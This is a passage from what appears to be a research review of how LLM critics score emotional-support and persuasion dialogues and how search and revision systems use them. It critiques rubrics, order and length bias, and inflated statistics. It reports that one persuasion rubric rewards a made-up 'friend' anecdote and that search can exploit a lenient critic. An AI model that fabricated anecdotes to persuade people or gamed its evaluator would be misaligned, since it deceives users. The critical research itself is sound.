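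This reply offers comfort and some help with the problem, so it should get a 4 on the 0 to 5 scale. It would probably also get a 4 for empathy under Ye and colleagues' descriptions, except that it has four sentences and 61 words. Their empathy prompt doesn't define "overly long", but their overall quality prompt sets the limit at two sentences or 40 words. By that standard, the reply gets at most 2.

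Another supporter replies, "Ouch, and your dad laughing must have made it worse. Do you want to talk about what happened?"

| Reply | 0 to 5 scale | 1 to 5 scale with the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 4 | 2 |
| Shorter | 2, or 3 if the question counts as help | 4 |

Both rubrics are presented as measures of empathy, but they rank the replies in opposite orders. They also conflict over advice. Zhang and colleagues' helpfulness prompt has the critic consider how many recommendations a reply makes, while Ye and colleagues' overall prompt caps the score at 2 for any reply that lists suggestions.

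Ye and colleagues had good reason to discourage length, since language models often write wordy, formulaic replies to people in distress. But two sentences is a very strict limit. In one of their sample conversations, a researcher wants to drop out, and the trained model answers in four sentences and 45 words, beginning by telling the researcher that "quitting isn't an option yet". The rule would cap this reply's score at 2 for its length alone, and it would do the same to a much kinder reply of that length.

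Ye and colleagues describe the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores as strong. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, ranged from 0.47 for informativeness to 0.76 for understanding. It was 0.57 for overall quality, so one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

Average scores from different rubrics are not comparable either. Zhang and colleagues' best system got 2.64 out of 5 for empathy, and the same critic's average was only 3.2 to 3.3 on a sample of human replies that had already passed a quality filter. The system's score is therefore less poor than it sounds.

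### A scale for persuasion

Li and colleagues describe five points on their scale for persuasion strategy.

| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | makes a compelling argument that fits the persuadee's concerns, with advanced techniques and high empathy |
| 0.8 | answers the persuadee's position with a solid reason or clear emotional appeal |
| 0.5 | relies on slogans or vague moralising |
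| 0.2 | dismisses objections or talks down to the persuadee |
| 0.0 | uses hostility or pressure, or ignores the goal |

Examples of advanced techniques include foot-in-the-door, emotional stories and expert opinions. The scale therefore measures how well the reply follows ideas about good persuasion, and the critic has no information about whether the persuadee was persuaded.

In one sample conversation, Bob wants Alice to consider an electric violin, and Alice asks what professional violinists think. Li and colleagues' system, playing Bob, brings up "one of my friends, a classical violinist". This could earn a high score as a story or an expert opinion, because the strategy scale has no penalty for making up a friend. But the same reply could get only 0.2 on the prompt's separate coherence scale, which gives that score to replies that introduce facts from outside the conversation.

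### Did the reply use the strategy, and was it the right one?

A critic can judge whether a reply carries out its intended strategy, or whether that strategy was right at that point in the conversation. Papers often treat these as one question, but the first is much easier to judge.

If a planner chooses Self-disclosure and the reply is "Have you tried a morning routine?", the reply fails to carry out the strategy because it discloses nothing. Anyone with the strategy definitions can check whether a reply carries out the chosen strategy, and there is usually a correct answer.

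Whether Self-disclosure was the right choice depends on the conversation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a seeker has no motivation to go to work and asks, "Do you do anything to keep yourself motivated?" The human supporter answers with Self-disclosure, but the model chooses Question. Zhang and colleagues call this a strategy mismatch, which seems fair because the seeker asked about the supporter's own experience, though most messages do not call for one strategy so clearly.

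Their prompt for finding errors gives the critic the conversation, the strategy and the reply. If there is an error, the critic has to choose one type:

- strategy mismatch
- lack of empathy
- early emotion shift, which means moving on before acknowledging the feeling
- template response, which means a generic reply
- emotion misread
- other

These error types overlap. The example of a strategy mismatch is a model giving advice to a sad user without acknowledging the sadness, and the example of an early emotion shift is a model suggesting meditation or a walk to a user in pain. A critic could reasonably put either example under either label, so its judgment of whether there is an error at all is probably more reliable than its counts of each type.

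Zhang and colleagues also built 21,370 training pairs, each marking the human's strategy as better than a model's. Two models each supplied about half of the pairs. If each model made one prediction for each of the 14,763 supporter messages in the data, the researchers treated about 72% of the predictions as mistakes. It's hard to believe that nearly three quarters of them were bad choices, though some surely were.

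In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted strategies in ESConv by turn, meaning everything a supporter writes before the seeker answers. Of 13,767 turns, 2,525 (18%) used more than one strategy, and one used seven. A supporter might name the seeker's feeling and then ask a question. Even after merging repeats, the researchers found 193 different sequences of strategies. A critic that expects one strategy per turn could mark the second half of a good reply as a mistake.

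The other reason comes from comparing replies with human ratings. Bai and colleagues built three systems on BlenderBot, an older dialogue model, and prompted several large language models. They measured how often each system used exactly the same sequence of strategies as the human supporter. Six raters with a background in psychology then scored replies to 25 conversations on a scale of 1 to 7. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

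| Replies from | Same strategies as the human | Average length | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, plans each utterance | 19% | 18.3 | 3.80 |
| BlenderBot, picks a whole sequence | 11% | 26.5 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 50.4 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 50.1 | 5.60 |
| BlenderBot, predicts a strategy with each word | 2% | 27.1 | 4.44 |
| Human supporters | | | 4.42 |

The system that best matched the human strategies got the lowest average rating, but this doesn't show that matching them makes replies worse. Its overall rating was not significantly below the human supporters', and it wrote the shortest replies. The raters told Bai and colleagues that they tended to favour long, comprehensive replies, so length may explain much of the ranking.

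GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were rated significantly higher than the human supporters, even though they chose the same strategy as the humans less than 10% of the time. A critic that counted every departure from the human's choice as an error would rank DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom. A better prompt would ask the critic whether a strategy is acceptable at that point in the conversation, and would let it accept several.

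These ratings also make the 40-word limit look doubtful, since many of the replies Bai and colleagues' raters liked best would probably exceed it. But the raters read isolated replies, and a seeker in a real chat might find replies that long tiring.

### Single scores or comparisons

So far the critic has given each reply its own score, which researchers call pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the critic reads two replies or conversations and picks the better one. This should be easier, because the critic doesn't have to distinguish a 3 from a 4.

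Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation gives some support for this. Three licensed psychology experts scored 100 dialogues from one system and compared two systems on 100 samples. Agreement is measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Quality | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Professionalism | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Empathy | 0.42 | 0.45 |
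| Helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The experts agreed more on comparisons than on scores for every quality, but the difference is large only for fluency. Zhang and colleagues call the agreement on comparisons "substantial", which seems too strong for empathy, where kappa is 0.45. The two columns also aren't quite comparable, because the usual Fleiss' kappa, like plain kappa, ignores how far apart two scores are. This makes agreement on a scale with many scores look worse than it is.

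Comparisons also can't show that both replies are bad, so they are a poor way to decide whether a system is good enough to use. And they need more judgements, since six systems make 15 pairs to compare but need only six sets of single scores.

The best-known bias in pairwise judging is the order effect, where the critic favours a reply because it came first or second. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and record a tie if the critic picks a different reply the second time. A critic that always picks the first reply then produces only ties, which are much better than false winners.

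Having the critic judge each pair in both orders can also make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose reply A is slightly better than B, and the critic picks A 80% of the time when A comes first but 50% when it comes second. If the order is random, a single verdict is right 65% of the time. If the critic judges both orders independently, it picks A twice in 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5) and B twice in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). In the other 50%, its verdicts disagree and count as a tie. If researchers leave out the ties, the critic's accuracy appears to be 80%, so papers that use this method should report how many ties there were.

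### ESC-Judge

*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) evaluates emotional support entirely through pairwise judgements. GPT-4o plays a seeker with a given problem, life history and personality, and talks separately to two support systems for up to 20 turns each. The critic, OpenAI's o1-mini, reads both conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie on each of nine dimensions.

The dimensions come from Clara Hill's theory of helping, which also inspired the strategies in ESConv. Hill divides helping into exploration, insight and action. The two researchers used GPT-4o to draft dimensions for each stage from Hill's textbook, then edited them. They then tested the rubric on 50 pairs of conversations and reworded or dropped any dimension on which the annotators' kappa was below 0.5.

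| Stage | What the critic compares |
|---|---|
| Exploration | empathic understanding; encouraging the seeker to express emotions; exploring thoughts and stories |
| Insight | building trust; noticing whether the seeker is ready for insight; gentle challenges and interpretations |
| Action | clarifying the change the seeker wants; checking readiness and working together; thinking up and weighing options |

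The "gentle challenges" in ESC-Judge are close to something Liu and colleagues left out of ESConv because it needs professional experience. ESC-Judge therefore sets a somewhat higher standard for supporters than ESConv does.

For each dimension, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The score for a stage is the average of its three dimensions, so two wins and a tie give (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. Madani and Srihari average this score over 25 simulated seekers, and a system that scores above 0.5 wins the stage. A score of 0.51 therefore counts the same as 0.95, although with 25 seekers 0.51 could easily be chance.

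The study tested three language models, each with and without Hill's guidelines in its prompt. The versions with guidelines won in all three stages, with the smallest margin in the action stage. In one example, a small Llama model with the guidelines asks a PhD student how it feels to be guilty about neglecting the family, while an OpenAI model without them gives numbered lists of tips. The critic, o1-mini, prefers the Llama model on exploration. Because the guidelines and the rubric come from the same theory, this shows that o1-mini can recognise Hill's approach, but not that the approach helped.

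The two systems also don't answer the same messages. They start with the same seeker, but the conversations soon diverge, and the seeker may happen to talk more with one system than the other. Averaging over 25 seekers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

o1-mini judges each pair of conversations in both orders to deal with order effects, and a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes. Madani and Srihari ran it at a temperature of 1.0, so some verdicts will change by chance rather than because of the order. Comparing all six systems this way takes 6,750 judgements (375 pairs × 9 dimensions × 2 orders), while scoring each conversation once on each dimension would take 1,350.

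Two PhD-level annotators judged 100 of the pairs on the same dimensions. Madani and Srihari left out ties and calculated how often the critic and the annotators picked the same winner.

| Stage | Single dimensions | Whole stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 88% of 230 | 86% of 28 |
| Insight | 73% of 242 | 83% of 29 |
| Action | 74% of 322 | 85% of 27 |

Madani and Srihari describe the whole-stage results as showing human-level reliability, but those results rest on very few cases. For exploration, the 86% is 24 of 28 cases, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 94%. Without ties, guessing would be right half the time.

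The results for single dimensions are more useful. Agreement was 91% on empathic understanding but only 58% on whether the supporter noticed the seeker's readiness for insight. With 71 cases, 58% can't be distinguished from guessing. The gap may exist because empathy often shows in a reply's wording, while readiness has to be inferred from hints over several turns. A researcher could reasonably use ESC-Judge to compare how two systems explore feelings, but not to compare their timing.

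### Trained scorers and combined critics

Two projects from 2024 tried to improve critics by using human scores directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FEEL*, combined three models: ERNIE-Bot 4.0, GLM-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model first wrote its own steps for judging a quality such as helpfulness. It then gave a probability for each score from 0 to 3 instead of choosing one. If a model gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, its score would be

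0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8

FEEL averages ten such scores from each model, then takes a weighted average across the three models. Each model's weight is its rank correlation with human scores on 200 conversations, divided by the sum of the three correlations. For helpfulness, the correlations were 0.41 for ERNIE-Bot, 0.39 for GLM-4 and 0.36 for GPT-3.5, so the weights were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which is almost the same as a plain average.

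The combination's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores for helpfulness. It beat the best single model on five of the six qualities, but ERNIE-Bot alone did slightly better on coherence. These figures are slightly inflated because the combination's weights came from the same 200 conversations. The human scores also came from six computer science students, who could see each other's scores when they revised large disagreements.

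In a separate test, FEEL ranked seven support systems on ten topics. Its average rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the best single model and below zero for BLEU and ROUGE. GLM-4 and GPT-3.5 together reached 0.39, so FEEL's third model added very little.

The other project was ESC-Eval, a benchmark in which people rated conversations between support systems and simulated seekers. The project used these ratings to train a scorer called ESC-RANK. A trained scorer learns the raters' standards from examples, so it depends less on the wording of a rubric. It also learns their biases, and may do badly on conversations unlike those in its training data. Madani and Srihari object that ESC-RANK learned from only five utterances at a time, too few to judge a whole support conversation.

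Later researchers kept parts of both projects. In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang and colleagues adapted ESC-Eval's empathy scale but gave it to GPT-4.1 mini instead of a trained scorer. Madani and Srihari also used a single critic, though they suggest that several might give steadier results. Li and colleagues used two critics on the same replies and reported their scores separately, so readers can check whether combining them would have helped. Three graduate students scored the replies with the same rubric. The table gives persuasion strategy scores for systems built on Llama 3 8B, with the average of the two critics added.

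| System | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5.1 | Average | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| MindDial, prompted | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Full-layer fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| LatentQA | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues' system | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The critics rank the prompt-only system very differently. GPT-5.1 places it above the prompted version of MindDial, a method that first infers the other person's mental state, while Llama 3.3 places it last. The average of their scores puts all six systems in the same order as the human raters do and is never more than about 0.05 from the human score. On negotiation, however, GPT-5.1 alone was closer to the human scores than the average for five of the six systems built on the same model.

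## Choosing a reply by simulating what the listener would say next

The simplest way to use a critic during a conversation is to write several replies, have the critic compare them, and send the best one. The debating system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) works roughly this way. Students and language models debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, one side arguing from the left and the other from the right.

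For its opening statement, the system writes three one-sentence claims. A "most persuasive choice agent", another prompted model, then picks one based on its tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and call to action. On later turns, the system goes through the opponent's sentences and writes three candidates for every kind of answer the debate rules allow, such as a counterclaim or a demand for reasons. The agent then picks one to five sentences from the whole pool.

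Crowd workers then compared short excerpts from the debates, with seven people judging each of 1,386 pairs. Robinson and colleagues converted the choices into a scale from 0 for the least persuasive of the 22 debaters to 1 for the most persuasive.

| Model | Single prompt | With selection | With selection and retrieved arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
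| Mistral Medium | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Without retrieved arguments, the selecting system clearly beat a single prompt with Grok 3, barely beat it with Mistral Medium, and lost to it with GPT-4o. These scores are for the whole system, which also writes its candidates differently from the single prompt, so they don't show how well the agent chooses. Testing that would require having people compare the sentences it picked with the ones it rejected.

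Choosing the reply with the highest score also tends to select one that the critic has overrated. Suppose three replies are equally good, and the critic's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The chosen reply will be overrated by about 0.4 points on average, because the highest score goes to the reply with the most favorable error. With ten candidates, it will be overrated by about 0.8 points.

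The choice agent also judges only how a sentence reads, and not how the listener might answer it.

### Asking a simulated persuadee

Yu and colleagues judge a possible reply by how the persuadee might respond. Their system, GDP-Zero, uses ChatGPT to write the persuader's messages, play the persuadee, and estimate how promising each simulated conversation is.

To make this estimate, GDP-Zero adds a line in which the persuader asks for a donation. In the main text the line is "Would you like to make a donation?", and the appendix version is worded slightly differently and names Save the Children. ChatGPT then answers ten times as the persuadee, at a temperature of 1.1, and each answer falls into one of five categories.

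| Persuadee's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Agrees to donate | 1 |
| Reacts positively without agreeing | 0.5 |
| Stays neutral | 0 |
| Reacts negatively without refusing | −0.5 |
| Refuses to donate | −1 |

The value of the conversation is the average of the ten answers, as with Deng and colleagues' goal critic. That critic judges the conversation from outside, whereas here the simulated listener answers the key question itself. This seems better than asking a model for its opinion of an argument, but it makes the value depend on how ChatGPT plays a persuadee. The prompt may encourage generosity, because its only example conversation has a persuadee who worries that donations fund someone's "high life" but still gives a dollar.

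The scale is also questionable. Ten positive reactions average 0.5, and so do seven donations, one neutral answer and two refusals, although a charity would much prefer the second set.

### The search

GDP-Zero can choose from seven strategies: a logical, emotional or credibility appeal, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". Yu and colleagues left out personal stories and the persuader's own example because they considered them unsuitable for a chatbot.

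Trying every sequence of strategies would take far too long, so GDP-Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree starts from the real conversation, and each branch is a sequence of strategies, such as a logical appeal followed by a request. Each simulation has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the real conversation, the system repeatedly follows the strategy with the highest selection score until it reaches a point it has not explored. ChatGPT writes the persuader's message and the persuadee's answer along the way.
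2. **Expansion.** ChatGPT suggests the next strategy 15 times. The system adds one to each strategy's count, so that none has a probability of zero, and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. **Evaluation.** The simulated persuadee answers the donation question ten times, which gives the value.
4. **Update.** The system adds this value to the running average of every strategy on the path.

The selection score is

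score = Q + c × p × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the strategy's average value so far, p is its probability from the expansion step, N is how often the search has tried it from this point, and T is the total number of tries of all strategies from this point. The constant c is 1. The first term favours strategies that have done well, and the second favours likely strategies that the search has neglected. Yu and colleagues' printed formula leaves out p, probably by mistake, since their system calculates it. He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*, who reused the code, include it.

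GDP-Zero's search tree stores strategies rather than fixed messages because a simulated persuadee sometimes gives an odd answer, and everything the search built on that answer would be wrong too. It writes up to three versions of each exchange and picks among them at random, so one odd answer has less effect on the search.

### Two strategies, five simulations

Suppose there are only two strategies, an emotional appeal with a probability of 0.6 and a logical appeal with 0.4. Untried strategies start with a Q of 0, so both scores are 0 at first. The system breaks the tie by choosing the more likely strategy, the emotional appeal.

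| Simulation | Emotional: score | Logical: score | Strategy tried | Value found | Its new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | emotional | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | emotional | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.57 | logical | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | logical | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.62 | logical | 0.5 | 0.40 |

In the second simulation, for example, the emotional appeal scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.50, so the search tries it again and follows the conversation one exchange further. The persuadee is now less willing to give, which lowers the appeal's average to 0.05. The search then tries the logical appeal for the first time, and that appeal stays ahead.

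After the last simulation, GDP-Zero chooses the strategy it has tried most often. In this example that is the logical appeal, by three tries to two. The system has stored up to three versions of that appeal, each with its own average value. If simulations 3, 4 and 5 each used a different version, the versions have values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the system sends the third because its value is highest.

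That last choice rests on very little evidence. Each stored version includes both the persuader's message and the persuadee's simulated answer, so the third version may have been chosen only because its simulated answer happened to be more favorable. The problem was worse in the human study, where the system had seven strategies and ran only ten simulations per reply.

### ChatGPT as the judge

Yu and colleagues first tested GDP-Zero on 154 turns from 20 PersuasionForGood conversations. At each turn, ChatGPT wrote one reply with the search and one without, then judged which would better help convince the persuadee. "Starting Q" is the value that the search gives to an untried strategy.

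| Simulations | Starting Q | Time | Preferred to plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 18 s | 50.65% |
| 10 | 0 | 36 s | 50.86% |
| 20 | 0 | 75 s | 53.24% |
| 50 | 0 | 740 s | 59.32% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36 s | 57.79% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 36 s | 53.03% |

With the default settings, five or ten simulations made no visible difference. Fifty raised the preference to 59.32% but took over 12 minutes. Raising the starting Q to 0.25 increased the preference nearly as much in 36 seconds, perhaps because it makes the search try more strategies before choosing one. But Yu and colleagues tried several settings on the same turns, and a single run of 154 comparisons has a margin of error of about eight points, so the best results are probably a little too high.

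When both replies were identical, ChatGPT, the judge, picked the first one 95.45% of the time. Yu and colleagues therefore put the replies in random order and took a majority of five verdicts. This makes the comparison fair, but the winner is random whenever ChatGPT chooses by position, which pulls the results towards 50%. ChatGPT's real preference for the searched replies may therefore be stronger than the measured 59%. ChatGPT also tended to prefer longer replies, with a correlation of 0.29, though Yu and colleagues point out that a good logical argument may need more words.

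Comparing the replies with those of the original human persuaders is less informative. ChatGPT chose its own replies over the humans' about 89% of the time without the search and 87% to 91% of the time with it, which leaves little room for the search to show an effect. When Codex, an older OpenAI model, wrote the replies, the search raised the win rate over humans from 38% to 45%. Most of that gain came from sending the stored message with the highest value; without this step, the rate was 41%. When ChatGPT wrote the replies, the same step changed the rate by 0.1 points.

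Two years later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, reran GDP-Zero with GPT-4o mini and 50 simulations. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose GDP-Zero's persuasion replies 58.66% of the time, very close to the original result, but its emotional-support replies only 52.00% of the time.

Their own method simulates whole conversations and makes the strategies in the best one more likely next time. If a strategy had a probability of 0.2, one update raises its weight by 0.8 times the step size and lowers the weight of every other strategy in proportion to its probability. The simplest version won 68.61% of comparisons on persuasion and 63.40% on emotional support, and took less time than GDP-Zero. A deeper version won 77.49% and 74.50% but needed about 17 minutes. Human annotators compared only the two versions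 with each other, so all the evidence that either beats GDP-Zero comes from a model.

### What people thought

Yu and colleagues also had crowd workers talk to one of three chatbots, GDP-Zero, plain ChatGPT or RAP, and then fill in a survey. GDP-Zero used ten simulations and a starting Q of 0.25, so each reply took about 35 seconds. Plain ChatGPT used whichever strategy it rated most likely. RAP chose its strategies by rules based on expert knowledge, and ChatGPT wrote the messages. After exclusions, 40 surveys remained for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT and 36 for RAP. Ratings run from 1 to 5, except for the probability of donating.

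| | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |
| Convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Strong arguments | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 |
| Manipulative (lower is better) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 |
| Natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 |

Yu and colleagues mark GDP-Zero's advantage as significant in every row except the first. Some of these differences look less significant than reported. For "convincing", they give a p-value below 0.01, but an ordinary two-sided t-test against ChatGPT, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives about 0.08. The result for intention to donate is better supported, with a p-value of about 0.007.

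The probability of donating is the measure closest to the system's goal. It was 0.79 for the chatbot with search and 0.73 for the other, and the difference was not marked as significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.23, so the search might have helped a fair amount or done slight harm. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.06 would take around 600 people per chatbot. The probabilities come from the survey, so they probably reflect what people said they would do rather than money they gave.

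People found GDP-Zero less manipulative, though one might expect a system that simulates its listeners' answers to seem more so. The timing of its donation requests may partly explain this. It made fewer requests than plain ChatGPT in the first five turns and more in the next five.

### Searching only when unsure

A wait of 35 seconds is awkward in any chat and worse when someone is upset. DPDP, a system by He and colleagues, therefore uses two planners. The fast one is a small trained model, like PPDPP's planner, that gives each strategy a probability. The slow one is GDP-Zero's tree search, which takes its probabilities from the fast planner and its values from PPDPP's goal critic.

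DPDP searches only when the fast planner gives its top two strategies similar probabilities. If it gives Question 0.42 and Reflection of Feelings 0.38, the gap is 0.04 and the system will probably search. If the top two are 0.70 and 0.10, it will probably use the first without searching. The exact threshold depends on earlier gaps. To search on about a quarter of turns, DPDP searches whenever the current gap is among the smallest quarter so far. Search would therefore do little to correct the planner when it gives a wrong strategy a much higher probability than the others.

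He and colleagues count three model calls per turn without search, one each for the supporter's message, the simulated seeker's answer and the critic's verdict. With a real seeker, the fast planner would need only the first call. With ten simulations, a turn can take 30 calls. They varied the share of turns on which DPDP searched in 130 ESConv test cases. The conversation counts here are calculated from the published rates.

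| Turns with search | Successes out of 130 | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 117 | 90.0% | 3.61 |
| 21.9% | 119 | 91.5% | 3.42 |
| 46.5% | 126 | 96.9% | 2.95 |
| 68.3% | 127 | 97.7% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 129 | 99.2% | 2.13 |

Searching on about half the turns gave most of the benefit. But He and colleagues call conversations this short "clearly unrealistic", since two exchanges are unlikely to resolve anyone's problem. They attribute the short length to the critic misjudging the seeker's state.

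The search makes such errors more likely to matter, because it looks for strategies that lead to a good verdict from the critic, and the same critic then decides whether the conversation has succeeded. Even when He and colleagues started the search with equal probabilities for all eight strategies, the critic judged 128 of the 130 conversations successful. They explain that several strategies are often acceptable in emotional support. That is true, but a lenient critic would produce the same result.

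In bargaining, results can also be checked against the buyer's share of the available discount. Searching on every turn raised the deal rate from 74% to 97% but lowered the buyer's average share from 0.41 to 0.27. Failed deals count as zero in that average, so the share per completed deal fell by about half, from 0.55 to 0.28. The additional deals came largely from the buyer conceding more on price. Emotional-support conversations have no price that would show a similar trade-off.

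He and colleagues also had three annotators compare 50 emotional-support dialogues, but only between DPDP's fast planner and PPDPP, so people never judged the search. The annotators preferred DPDP overall, which gave more advice but was less comforting than PPDPP. For the overall rating, they were asked which assistant could "better solve the patient's problem", and that wording probably favoured advice. DPDP's training may also have favoured advice, because it lowered the reward for "feels better" from 0.5 to 0.1 and kept the reward for "solved" at 1.0.

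### Learning the values in advance

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) does not search during the conversation. A language model proposes four strategies, a small network estimates how well the conversation will eventually go after each, and the system uses the one with the highest estimate. This takes about four model calls per turn. Another prompt labels the user's emotion after each message, and the model uses these labels when proposing strategies.

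The network learns its estimates from simulated practice conversations. After each turn, its target for the strategy it used is

target = reward now + discount × highest estimate at the next turn

Suppose the critic gives a reward of 0.1, the best strategy at the next turn has an estimate of 0.6, and the discount is 0.9. The target is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the network had estimated 0.40, training raises that estimate towards 0.64. Over many conversations, good endings raise the estimates for the strategies that led to them, so the network learns to account for later turns without simulating them when it chooses a strategy.

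| Model used on ESConv | Success without learned values | Success with them | Average turns with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 87.5% | 96.5% | 2.70 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 89.2% | 98.1% | 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.0% | 98.8% | 2.31 |

The learned values helped with all three models, but the rates are hard to compare with each other or with DPDP's because in each row the same model plays the supporter, the seeker and the critic. Qwen 1.8B did better than Vicuna, a model about seven times its size. It may be a better supporter, but it could just as well be an easier seeker to please or a more lenient critic. Rakib and colleagues justify using Vicuna as a critic by citing an F1 score above 90% on both bargaining and emotional support, but Deng and colleagues' figure for emotional support was only 83.6%. Rakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the critic sometimes ends ESConv conversations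 too early.

On PersuasionForGood, Rakib and colleagues report success rates of 91% for DialogXpert with Qwen2.5 14B, 47% for plain prompting and 33% for GDP-Zero. Yu and colleagues found the reverse order for GDP-Zero and plain ChatGPT. The measures differ, since Rakib and colleagues require a conversation to succeed within a turn limit, and GDP-Zero's conversations lasted 9.1 turns on average. A system that waits before asking for money will do badly on such a test even if its individual messages are more persuasive.

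Four people also compared DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 emotional-support conversations, with both systems using Vicuna. DialogXpert won 51% of the overall judgements and lost 41%, or about 41 judgements to 33. This difference could easily be due to chance.

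## Revising a reply from a critic's comments

Selection can only return a reply that the system has already written. If every candidate gives advice before asking what happened, the best one does too. Revision avoids this limit because a critic explains what is wrong with a draft, and the system writes a new version with that explanation in its prompt.

1. A model writes a draft.
2. A critic scores it on one or more qualities.
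3. The same critic, or another one, describes what to change.
4. The writer produces a new version.
5. The system returns to step 2, unless the score has passed a threshold or stopped rising, or the rounds have run out.

Suppose a seeker writes, "My sister hasn't spoken to me since her wedding. Mum says I should just apologise." The draft reply is "That sounds hard. Family matters, so try reaching out to her." A critic might give this 2 out of 5 for guidance. A writer who saw only that score might add more tips. From a written comment such as "Ask what happened at the wedding before suggesting anything", the writer would learn both what is wrong and how to fix it.

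The system still needs scores, or comparisons, to tell whether a rewrite helped. If the draft scores 3.4 and three successive rewrites score 4.1, 4.3 and 3.9, a system that always sends the last version sends the 3.9, even though the critic scored an earlier rewrite higher. Keeping the highest-scoring version avoids this, but its score will tend to be too high, as happens when a critic picks among candidates.

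### Two early systems

Two systems from 2023 used written advice without revising a draft. In one, *Ask an Expert* (Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao, 2023), a smaller dialogue model learns to use advice given before it writes its reply. With the largest version of GPT-3 as the expert, the system trailed human supporters on helpfulness by 7 percentage points, down from 23.

*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) tests ICL-AIF, a method in which the critic gives advice between conversations. Two models haggle over a balloon, a critic gives one of them three suggestions, and they play again. Over 500 games, GPT-3.5's average selling price rose from $16.26 to $17.03 with the critic's suggestions. It rose to $16.83 with three suggestions picked at random from ten the researchers had written in advance, and Claude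 Instant did better with the random suggestions than with the critic's. Comments on the actual game therefore helped little more than general advice about haggling.

### TheraJudge and TheraAgent

Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, built TheraAgent, a full loop of four components that revises single replies to people describing mental-health problems.

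| Component | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator (TheraJudge) | Qwen2.5 7B, trained on human ratings | scores the reply |
| Critic | Qwen2.5 7B | finds faults in clarity, tone, personal fit and conciseness |
| Coach | Qwen2.5 7B | suggests changes for each quality scored below 5 |
| Therapist | Llama 3.1 8B | rewrites the reply |

The loop runs for up to eight rounds. It stops early if the scores settle or pass a threshold, and returns the best version it has found.

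TheraJudge scores replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: guidance, informativeness, relevance, safety, empathy, helpfulness and understanding. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 8,000 rated examples and tested it on another 2,000, keeping similar seeker messages from appearing in both sets. The examples come from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), in which three people with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 conversations.

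For each training example, the model produces 16 answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Part of the reward penalises badly formatted output. The rest is a weighted sum:

R = 0.10 × guidance + 0.10 × informativeness + 0.10 × relevance + 0.20 × safety + 0.25 × empathy + 0.15 × helpfulness + 0.10 × understanding

One point of empathy therefore raises the overall score as much as two and a half points of guidance. Safety has a high weight, but a low safety score doesn't disqualify a reply, so a reply with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else still gets 4.2.

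A bigger problem is that the formula as printed adds up TheraJudge's own scores and never compares them with the human ratings. A judge trained on this formula alone would learn to give every reply a 5. TheraJudge's scores do follow the human ratings, so the actual reward presumably included some comparison with them.

### What the agreement figures measure

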